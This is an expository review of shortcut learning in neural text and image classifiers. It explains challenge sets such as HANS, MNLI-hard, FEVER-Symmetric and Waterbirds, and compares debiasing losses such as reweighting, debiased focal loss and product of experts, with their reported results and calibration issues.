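# Debiasing neural classifiers against shortcut learning: methods and their performance on challenge sets

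## What shortcut learning is and how challenge sets expose it

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but is not part of the rule the task intends. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives the example of networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from particular hospitals. The tokens help predict the label because they tend to indicate the hospital, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, but they carry no information about the patient's lungs.

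The feature itself is the *shortcut*. Many researchers call it a "spurious correlation" or "dataset bias". *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as correlations in the data that let a model perform well on a task without acquiring all the knowledge the task was meant to require. A newer survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), explains that the word "spurious" fits because such correlations tend to change when the data come from a different source. Its title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Observers couldn't tell the difference as long as the trainer was present and knew the answer.

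When test data come from the same source as the training data, a shortcut is about as reliable as it was in training, so a classifier can score well by learning either the task or the shortcut. To tell the two apart, researchers build *challenge sets*, which are test sets where a known shortcut fails on many or all of the examples.

Most of the work on text uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The standard training set is MNLI, with about 393,000 labelled pairs from several genres of English. Its makers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined what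 people write under those instructions. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to add "not". In SNLI, an older dataset collected in the same way, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MNLI shows a similar trend. Words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" correlate with the contradiction label in both datasets.

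MNLI has at least two shortcuts. High word overlap between the sentences signals entailment, and negation in the hypothesis signals contradiction. An example is *bias-aligned* if the shortcut gives the right label and *bias-conflicting* if it gives the wrong one. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", so a classifier that only counted shared words would get this bias-aligned example right. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, even though all its words still appear in the premise, so the example is bias-conflicting. The negation shortcut also has bias-conflicting examples, such as a premise in which Jon stands in silence, which entails "Jon didn't say anything".

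### Why standard training finds the shortcut

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training set:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $\ell$ a loss such as cross-entropy. The formula weights every example equally and ignores whether the classifier has a good reason for its prediction. If a cue is right in nine of every ten examples that contain it, those nine pull the parameters towards using it, and the average loss falls quickly. Once the classifier is confident and correct on them, their gradients shrink almost to nothing. The remaining gradient then comes mainly from the examples where the cue is wrong, and there may be very few of these.

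In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Predicting entailment from this overlap gives the right label for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261. A classifier that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. Those 261 pairs may not teach it anything about word order either. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), so the classifier can fit these pairs by learning a second shortcut.

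Rarity is half of the explanation, and the other half is that the cue is easier to learn than the rule. Ye and colleagues, in the 2024 survey, describe a "simplicity bias" in deep networks, which favour the less complex of two patterns even when both predict the label equally well. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, observed this with an artificial shortcut. They attached a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's examples: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral. The number matched the true label in a fixed share of those examples, which they varied from 60% to 90%. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model that was the usual baseline in this literature, and tested it throughout training on two sets, one in which the number was always right and one in which it was always wrong. Within the first 10,000 training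 steps, accuracy rose to about 100% on the first set and fell to almost 0% on the second. The effect was stronger the more often the number was correct in training. Even in the 90% setting, only 27% of all training examples carried a correct number, but that was enough for BERT to rely on the number over the sentences.

An injected digit is a cruder cue than anything in real text. To study natural shortcuts, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, fine-tuned a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, rather than the usual 110 million, on unmodified MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy. They then sorted by hand 1,000 training examples on which the model was both confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of those the two sentences shared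 five or more words. The small network had learned much the same shortcuts that researchers had already found by inspection, a tendency that several debiasing methods exploit.

After training on MNLI, the larger BERT got 0% on pairs that differ only in which noun is the subject ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that the model cannot represent word order. Earlier work had found that the same pretrained model does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, and fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset should not have erased that ability. They infer, without having measured it, that the information was available but training on MNLI did too little to connect it to the label. This matters for debiasing because most methods leave the network as it is and change only what it learns from.

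### Partial-input baselines and MNLI-hard

The easiest test for a shortcut, called a partial-input baseline, is to train a classifier with an essential part of the input removed. Entailment is a relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple bag-of-words model on hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI's matched test set (whose genres also occur in training), compared with 34% and 35% for always giving the most common label.

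The same result appears in other datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found hypothesis-only models were more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. In reading comprehension, Ho and colleagues describe a model that scored 91% when given the question but not the passage, compared with 93% for the best standard model. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did better on another language model's data than on SNLI, which may mean that their hypotheses contain similar artifacts.

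A partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a classifier with access to the full input uses it. To test whether classifiers do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only model labelled correctly, and a "hard" part, which it did not. The hard part of MNLI is now a standard challenge set, MNLI-hard. The best of the three NLI systems they tested scored 77.0% on the whole matched set, 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. BERT does better but still shows a gap, scoring 84.6% on the full matched test set and 76.8% on the hard part in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020).

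MNLI-hard consists of the examples that a hypothesis-only model misclassified, so its labels conflict with the cues that model learned. It still contains shortcuts, although people sometimes treat it as free of them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it predicts the opposite of what it did before. A classifier could therefore improve on MNLI-hard just by learning to treat negation as evidence against contradiction.

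### HANS

MNLI-hard does not remove the word-overlap shortcut, because overlap can't be detected from the hypothesis alone. The standard challenge set for that shortcut is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built from templates. It targets three versions of the overlap cue, each narrower than the one before. A model using the *lexical overlap* heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. The *subsequence* heuristic also requires those words to be adjacent and in the same order in the premise, and the *constituent* heuristic requires them to form a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree. Each heuristic has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. Each template generates 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000.

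HANS is designed to rule out some other reasons for failure. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, so no pair depends on judging whether an event is plausible. Where a pair depends on a verb's grammar, the verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so predictions of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

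McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then ran it on HANS:

| Heuristic | Pair with entailment | Pair without entailment | BERT, entailed half | BERT, non-entailed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
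| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

These figures average about 55% because BERT labels almost every example "entailment", which is the correct label for half of HANS. A classifier that always gave that label would score exactly 50%, the same as a coin toss, so the overall score can't distinguish this behavior from guessing. Many papers report only the overall score, but accuracy on the non-entailed examples is always the number to look for. In the *Mind the Trade-off* experiments, for example, standard BERT scored 61.1% on HANS and 52.7% on the subsequence part. If accuracy on the entailed half of that part was near 99%, as in the table, then accuracy on the other half was only about 6%.

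The score also varies between training runs. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with six different random seeds and reported average accuracy of 98.1% on the entailed half and 26.7% on the non-entailed half, where the standard deviation was about six points. Averaging over a heuristic also hides large differences between its cases. In McCoy and colleagues' results, BERT recognised half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, but it never recognised that the main clause of such a sentence need not be true.

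Hard or strange sentences don't by themselves explain BERT's errors on HANS. The sentences are somewhat hard. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, while workers from the same population scored 92% on MNLI, and three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas BERT was nearly perfect only on the entailed pairs. Both kinds of pair use the same artificial vocabulary and much the same constructions, so a classifier confused by their style would make mistakes on both.

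### FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS

Two other pairs of training set and challenge set recur in this literature. FEVER is a fact verification dataset in which the classifier must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or contains too little information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) began with a partial-input baseline. BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label. Some of that advantage could come from world knowledge learned in pretraining, so they trained a different network on the claims twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones, which contain no such knowledge. Accuracy was 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage had to come from phrasing. The annotators had produced false claims by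 altering true ones, often with a negation. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of those of "failed to" come with the label "refutes".

The challenge set FEVER-Symmetric removes the cue by balancing it across labels. For example, one pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that describes him as English. A second pair keeps the relation but changes the fact, with the claim that he is an American actor and evidence that describes him as American. Swapping the evidence gives two more pairs, both labelled "refutes". Each claim and each piece of evidence now occurs once with each label, so no phrase in either predicts the label on its own, and a claim-only classifier scores 50%. The set was built by hand from 239 original pairs, which gave 956 in total, and it omits the "too little information" label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the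 ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. The design is cleaner than MNLI-hard's, where the cue points the wrong way, but the set is small, so small differences between methods on it deserve some suspicion.

The third task is paraphrase identification. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Few of the non-duplicates share many words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP with exactly the same words in a different order, and four fifths of those were paraphrases, so word overlap is a shortcut here too. They generated the missing examples by scrambling words. A tagger marks each word's part of speech and identifies names and places, and a search procedure then refills the resulting template with the sentence's own words, using a language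 model to favor natural sentences. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Annotators corrected or rejected the output, five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and only pairs with at least four raters in agreement were kept. A larger part of PAWS, built from Wikipedia sentences, adds paraphrases made by translating into German and back, but debiasing papers mostly use the QQP part.

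BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the QQP part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so a classifier that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. As with HANS, BERT's score is almost exactly what the shortcut alone would produce. The questions come from QQP, so a change of topic or vocabulary cannot explain the drop.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

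Researchers who work on images usually take a different route. Instead of writing a new test set, they divide the existing one. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the shortcut feature, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The corresponding loss, in the form that the 2024 survey gives, is

$$L_{\text{wg}}(\theta) = \max_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\ \big|\ (x, y) \in g\big]$$

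where $G$ is the set of groups. The average loss weights each group by its size. This one ignores size altogether, so a group of fifty images can determine it.

The usual illustration of shortcut learning is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another image collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on data with the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on either background.

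CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs labeled for dozens of attributes, and the debiasing task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, because blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, and they are typically the worst-performing group. CivilComments applies the same scheme to online comments labeled for toxicity. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, race or sexual orientation, because comments that mention some identities are toxic more often than the rest. Each group combines a toxicity label with one of eight identities. A comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap, unlike those in the other two datasets.

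The non-entailed half of HANS corresponds to the group of non-entailed examples with full word overlap, which is so small in MNLI that ordinary test data can hardly measure performance on it. But HANS differs from a test group in a way that matters when comparing methods. HANS consists of new sentences generated from templates, while a test group contains the same kinds of examples as the training set in different proportions. To succeed on a test group, a classifier only has to handle its rare training cases.

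### What a debiasing method has to show

Researchers judge every method by two numbers: in-distribution accuracy, measured on test data from the same source as the training data, and accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. Standard BERT trained on MNLI scores about 84% on MNLI and roughly 10% to 30% on the non-entailed half of HANS. Either number is easy to raise alone. A classifier that never predicted entailment would be perfect on the non-entailed half of HANS but wrong on every entailed example. In an experiment by Sanh and colleagues, a debiased model came close to this, scoring 97% on the non-entailed half and 28% on MNLI.

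Researchers have proposed five main ways to raise accuracy on challenge sets without losing too much accuracy on the standard test set. The first gives less weight in training to examples that the shortcut already solves. The second keeps the weights of those examples but softens their targets, so that the model is less certain about them. The third pulls the model's internal representations towards those of an unbiased model or pushes them away from those of a biased one. The fourth tries to improve performance on the worst group, either by minimising that group's loss directly or by refitting only the network's last layer on group-balanced data. The fifth repairs the dataset and leaves the training method unchanged.

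Proponents of these methods disagree about whether debiasing requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, and whether it removes the shortcut from the network or only keeps it from affecting the output. They also disagree about how well gains on HANS or Waterbirds transfer to other challenge sets, and whether larger pretrained models still need debiasing.

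## Giving less weight to examples the shortcut already solves

Bias-aligned examples far outnumber bias-conflicting ones in a dataset like MNLI, and one remedy is to weight examples differently. Researchers first train a *bias model*, an auxiliary classifier that can use little besides the shortcut, and check its prediction on each training example. If it predicts the right label with high confidence, the example is mostly evidence that the shortcut works, so it should get little weight in the main model's training. If it predicts the wrong label, the main model has to use other features to get the right one, so the example should get full weight.

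He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, state the assumption behind this approach. They split an input into biased features, such as particular word choices, and features that carry the real relation between the sentences. They assume that the biased features may be just as common at test time as in training, but that the probability of each label given those features changes. On this view, a debiasing method should correct the link between the biased features and the label, not delete the features. The word "not", for example, is part of what a hypothesis means, and a classifier that couldn't see it would fail at the task.

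### Building a bias model for a known shortcut

A few handcrafted features are enough to model the word-overlap shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a linear classifier with five. Two are yes-or-no features for whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words appear in the premise. The third is the percentage of its words that do. The last two are the average and maximum distance between the word vectors of one sentence and their closest matches in the other. The classifier has to give neutral and contradiction the same probability, so that it mainly learns to separate entailment from the other two labels. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020) uses similar features and adds whether the hypothesis forms a subtree of the premise's parse. Its classifier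 is a network with two hidden layers of six units each.

For shortcuts inside the hypothesis, researchers withhold the premise, using the partial-input baseline as a training tool rather than a diagnostic. He et al. fine-tuned BERT on MNLI hypotheses alone and got 52.5% accuracy. Their overlap-based model reached 65.4%, and a bag-of-words model given both sentences reached 66.1%.

A bias model should be accurate on the training distribution but fail where the shortcut fails. The overlap model of He and colleagues classified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS correctly, which is ideal for this purpose. The bag-of-words model captures more than the shortcut, because the words in two sentences carry much of their meaning. Training against it may make the main model less likely to learn things it needs. All these models require someone to have identified the shortcut. When nobody has, researchers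 use a deliberately weak network instead.

### The losses

Write $p_b(y)$ for the probability that the bias model gives the correct label and $p_m(y)$ for the main model's. *Example reweighting*, which Clark and colleagues included as a baseline, multiplies the usual cross-entropy loss by the bias model's probability of error:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -\big(1 - p_b(y)\big)\,\log p_m(y)$$

*Debiased focal loss*, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises that weight to a power:

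$$L_{\text{DFL}} = -\big(1 - p_b(y)\big)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m(y)$$

The original focal loss, developed for object detection, shrinks the loss on examples the classifier already gets right. The debiased version instead shrinks the loss on examples the bias model gets right. Setting γ to 0 gives standard training, and setting it to 1 gives example reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default, so an example keeps 1% of its weight when the bias model gives the right label a probability of 0.9. A gentler variant multiplies the loss by $1/p_b(y)$, which never falls below 1. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022) used this variant when they re-implemented several debiasing methods in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*.

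A *product of experts* (PoE) has no explicit weights. It multiplies the two models' predictions, rescales the result to sum to one, and applies cross-entropy to that:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_m + \log p_b\big), \qquad L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log \hat p(y)$$

Training updates the main model through this combined prediction, and at test time the main model predicts alone. Clark and colleagues call the method "bias product". He, Zha and Wang reached the same loss by thinking about residuals, the part of the target that a first model leaves unexplained. They froze the bias model, added its logits (the scores before the softmax) to the main model's, and trained the main model to supply what was missing. The loss is the same because adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and renormalising. Both groups train the bias model beforehand, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues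 train the two models together and stop the bias model's loss from changing any part of the network that the models share.

There is a probabilistic argument for multiplying. Let $x^b$ be the biased features and $x^{-b}$ everything else about the input. If the two are independent once the label is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}$$

The bias model estimates $p(y \mid x^b)$, and the factor $p(y)$ drops out on a dataset with balanced labels, such as MNLI. If the product has to match $p(y \mid x)$ and the bias model is fixed, the main model does best by estimating the remaining factor, $p(y \mid x^{-b})$, which is a prediction that doesn't use the shortcut. This method produces that prediction without needing an input with the shortcut removed, which nobody can construct in practice.

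### How PoE changes the gradient

Let $z_k$ be the main model's logit for class $k$. Since $\log p_m(k)$ equals $z_k$ minus a constant shared by all classes, the constant cancels in the softmax:

$$\hat p(k) = \frac{p_b(k)\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j p_b(j)\,e^{z_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{PoE}} = -z_y - \log p_b(y) + \log \sum_j p_b(j)\,e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{PoE}}}{\partial z_y} = \hat p(y) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{PoE}}}{\partial z_k} = \hat p(k) \ \text{ for } k \neq y$$

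This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with the combined prediction in place of the main model's own. If the bias model assigns probability 1 to the correct label, $\hat p(y)$ is also 1 and the gradient is zero. If it assigns every class the same probability, $\hat p$ equals $p_m$ and the gradient is the same as in standard training.

Suppose there are three classes and the main model has learned nothing yet, so it gives each class one third. The gradient on the correct logit is then:

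| Bias model's probability for the right class | Standard training | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| 0.05 | −0.67 | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.95 |

Under PoE, the gradient from the bias-conflicting example in the last row is more than nine times as large as the gradient from the bias-aligned example in the first row. It is also larger than it would be in standard training, whereas reweighting can only shrink a gradient.

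PoE also changes the gradient's direction. Suppose that in the last row the bias model assigns a probability of 0.90 to one wrong class and 0.05 to the other. Standard training gives both wrong logits a gradient of 0.33, and reweighting scales both by the same factor. PoE gives them gradients of 0.90 and 0.05, so it lowers the logit of the class that the bias model predicts much more than the other.

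The two methods also differ later in training. The weight $1 - p_b(y)$ stays fixed, but PoE's gradient depends on both models, so an example with almost no gradient under PoE gets a larger one if the main model starts getting it wrong. Suppose that, for the bias-aligned example in the first row, the main model now gives the right class a probability of only 0.1, with the rest split evenly. The combined prediction for the right class falls to 0.67 and the gradient grows to −0.33, compared with −0.09 under reweighting.

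### When multiplying or reweighting fails

Clark and colleagues looked for weaknesses by adding artificial shortcuts to MNLI. In one dataset, they put a token at the start of each hypothesis that named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mainly served to rule out one of the three labels. The bias model then gave the right label a probability of about one half on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting barely helped. With the token randomised at test time, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for standard training. PoE reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without the shortcut. Reweighting needs some examples on which the bias model does badly, while PoE can use the information that one class is unlikely.

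PoE did worse on a dataset built to break the independence assumption. In this dataset, the first token usually matched the label, but in a fifth of the examples it was random, and a second token at the end of the hypothesis indicated which case applied. The bias model saw only the first token. The main model saw both, and it learned to cancel the bias model's contribution when the second token showed that the first was random. After the bias model was removed, this correction left the main model biased against the label the first token indicated. On those examples, it gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

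*Learned-mixin* addresses this by letting the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each input:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_m + g(x)\log p_b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The form of $g$ keeps it positive, so the model cannot flip the bias model's prediction. On the dataset with two tokens, $g$ settled at about 0 where the first token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for PoE.

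The model can set $g(x)$ to 0 everywhere, in which case the bias model has no effect and training is standard again. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty, $\lambda H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log p_b)\big)$, where $H$ is entropy. Entropy is highest when the scaled bias prediction is uniform, so the penalty pushes $g$ away from zero. They tested it on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image and the shortcut is to give the usual answer for that type of question. On a test set with different usual answers, accuracy was 39.2% with standard training, 39.9% with PoE, 48.7% with learned-mixin and 52.1% with the penalty added. Clark and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the test sets, as earlier work had done, because they had no other data on which the shortcut failed. They acknowledge this as an important caveat, and it makes the 52.1% hard to compare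 with the other figures.

### Results on HANS

Three groups trained BERT on MNLI with these losses and reported HANS accuracy separately by heuristic and label. The last two columns of the table average over the three heuristics. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues report MNLI results on genres that are not in the training data, while the other two groups report results on genres that are.

| Source and method | MNLI | HANS | Entailed half | Non-entailed half |
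|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: standard | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98 | 26 |
| reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 78 | 61 |
| PoE | 83.0 | 67.9 | 65 | 71 |
| learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98 | 30 |
| learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96 | 36 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues: standard | 84.5 | 61.9 | 98 | 25 |
| PoE | 84.2 | 66.3 | 96 | 37 |
| debiased focal loss | 84.0 | 69.3 | 90 | 49 |
| Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues: standard | 84.8 | 65.6 | 99 | 32 |
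| reweighting by $1/p_b(y)$ | 84.8 | 67.0 | 99 | 35 |
| PoE | 84.2 | 69.9 | 98 | 42 |

Every method improves on standard training on HANS, and none loses more than about 1.3 points on MNLI. But the overall HANS scores don't show how differently the classifiers behave. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, PoE gained 45 points on the non-entailed half and lost 34 on the entailed half, where it recognised entailment in only 54% of lexical-overlap pairs. PoE had partly learned to tell the two classes apart and partly shifted towards answering "non-entailment" whenever the overlap was high. In the other two groups' experiments, PoE changed results on the entailed half very little and gained only 10 to 12 points on the non-entailed half. All three groups used the same loss function, so the difference probably lies in the bias models. Clark and colleagues trained theirs with equal total weight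 on entailed and non-entailed examples.

The ranking of methods also differs between papers. Reweighting beat PoE in Clark and colleagues' experiments but lost to it in Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues' experiments, although the two groups used different weights. Standard BERT's score varies by almost four points between research groups, as much as some of the reported gains. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised debiased focal loss's score to 72.0 by setting γ = 3, but they chose that value using HANS.

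Down-weighting is also safer than removal. He et al. compared fitting the residual with deleting every training example the bias model gets right. With the overlap-based bias model, deletion cut BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 51.7%, and on HANS the model almost never classified entailment examples correctly. Fitting the residual kept MNLI accuracy at 81.7% and improved HANS scores for both labels on all three heuristics.

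### Other challenge sets and transfer

On FEVER-Symmetric, where the shortcut lies in the phrasing of the claim, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias model trained only on claims. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with PoE and to 64.0% with debiased focal loss. On the ordinary development set, PoE did not reduce accuracy, while focal loss reduced it by about three points. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues got a much smaller gain from PoE, from 57.4% to 60.9%, with a bias model built on negation counts, frequent phrases and overlap. Some of the difference between the two gains may be noise, since the test set has fewer than a thousand pairs. On PAWS, the scrambled paraphrase pairs, the same group's PoE raised the F1 score (averaged over the two labels) from 31 to 44.

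Gains on MNLI-hard are modest. With a hypothesis-only bias model, PoE improved BERT from 77.6% to 79.2% on the version built from the mismatched development set, without lowering accuracy on the full set. Debiasing reduces ordinary test accuracy more when the main model is weaker. InferSent, an older sentence encoder, gained 4.1 points on the hard part of SNLI with debiased focal loss but lost almost 11 points on the ordinary test set.

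Multiplying in several bias models can address several shortcuts at once. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined the hypothesis-only model with the overlap model and got 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on the same hard set, near or above the score from using each bias model alone on the set it targets.

They also trained BERT on SNLI and evaluated it on 12 other datasets, most of them NLI datasets from different sources, to test whether debiasing helps beyond tests built around the shortcut. Both PoE and debiased focal loss improved on standard training in 10 of the 12. Most gains were under two points, and the largest was PoE's 3.8 points on SciTail, a dataset of science questions recast as entailment. The two exceptions were the matched and mismatched parts of MNLI, where they had expected no gain because MNLI shares SNLI's shortcuts. These results are encouraging, but they tuned the strength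 of debiasing separately on each target's development set. Standard training had no such setting to tune, so part of a one-point gain could come from the tuning.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues found that a bias model can improve a trained classifier without retraining it. At test time, they subtracted a multiple of the bias model's output from the classifier's output, which raised standard BERT's accuracy on HANS from 65.6% to 68.1%. The same subtraction raised their PoE model from 69.9% to 72.2%, so PoE had evidently not removed all of the shortcut's influence.

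### Can an example that the shortcut solves still teach the task?

Reducing the weight of an example that contains a shortcut wastes data if the main model would have learned the right lesson from it anyway. Clark and colleagues concede that their methods effectively shrink the training set. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tried to measure how often this matters. They took BERT, trained in the standard way on MNLI or FEVER, and compared it with each of two bias models, one that saw only the hypothesis or claim and one with very little capacity. They looked at the examples that BERT and the bias model both classified correctly, which made up 55% to 67% of the validation data. They removed each word in turn from these examples and recorded how far each model's score for the correct label fell. They then used cosine similarity to compare which words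 the two models depended on.

Two annotators judged 1,000 examples by hand to determine how low the similarity had to be before the models were using different evidence. By that threshold, BERT relied on different words from the bias model in about a third of the examples both classified correctly in three of the four settings, and in close to half in the fourth. In one MNLI example, the bias model predicted contradiction mainly from the word "never" in the hypothesis. BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis, which is much closer to the intended comparison of the two sentences.

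This undermines the idea that a main model will take the shortcut wherever one exists. It doesn't show how much down-weighting reduces accuracy, because Amirkhani and Pilehvar did not train debiased models in this study. They also point out that a model can ignore one shortcut and use another. The accuracy figures suggest that the reduction is usually small for BERT, about a point on MNLI, but substantial for InferSent. PoE's gradient provides a partial safeguard, since an example regains influence if the main model gets it wrong.

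A more precise bias model would reduce the waste. To test this, He and colleagues prefixed SNLI hypotheses with a word that often indicated the label. Deleting only the examples where that word indicated the correct label worked better than fitting the residual of a hypothesis-only model, because the hypothesis-only model had also learned legitimate features. Amirkhani and Pilehvar propose using the label as well. On FEVER, BERT was most likely to find its own evidence for supported claims, so these could keep more of their weight. Clark and colleagues think the ideal method would make the main model solve the examples without the shortcut, which requires control over how it reaches a prediction. Later versions of PoE attempt this by comparing the words that the main and bias models rely on.

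### What if the bias model's confidence is wrong?

All these losses use the bias model's probabilities as well as its chosen label, so they depend on its *calibration*. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the examples given a label with 80% probability have that label. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the effects of poor calibration in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. At the optimum of PoE, the main model's prediction is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p_b(y)$, so an error in $p_b(y)$ directly affects that prediction.

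Suppose there are two equally common labels. The shortcut alone gives entailment a probability of 0.8, and the meaning of the sentences alone gives it 0.6. Combining the two gives 0.86. Dividing by a well-calibrated bias prediction of 0.8 and renormalising recovers the 0.6. But if the bias model is overconfident and predicts 0.95, the same calculation gives entailment only 0.24, so the main model over-corrects and learns the wrong answer. An underconfident bias model leaves some of the shortcut in.

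Xiong and colleagues prove a general version for two balanced classes. Once the calibration error passes a threshold, the main model agrees with the true rule on fewer examples as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the rule leaves more doubt about the label, as it often does in NLI, where people disagree about labels. They also prove that the main model departs from the best in-distribution prediction, and so loses in-distribution accuracy, exactly when the bias model gives the best label a higher probability than the full input warrants. An overconfident bias model can therefore lower accuracy on both the ordinary test set and the challenge set.

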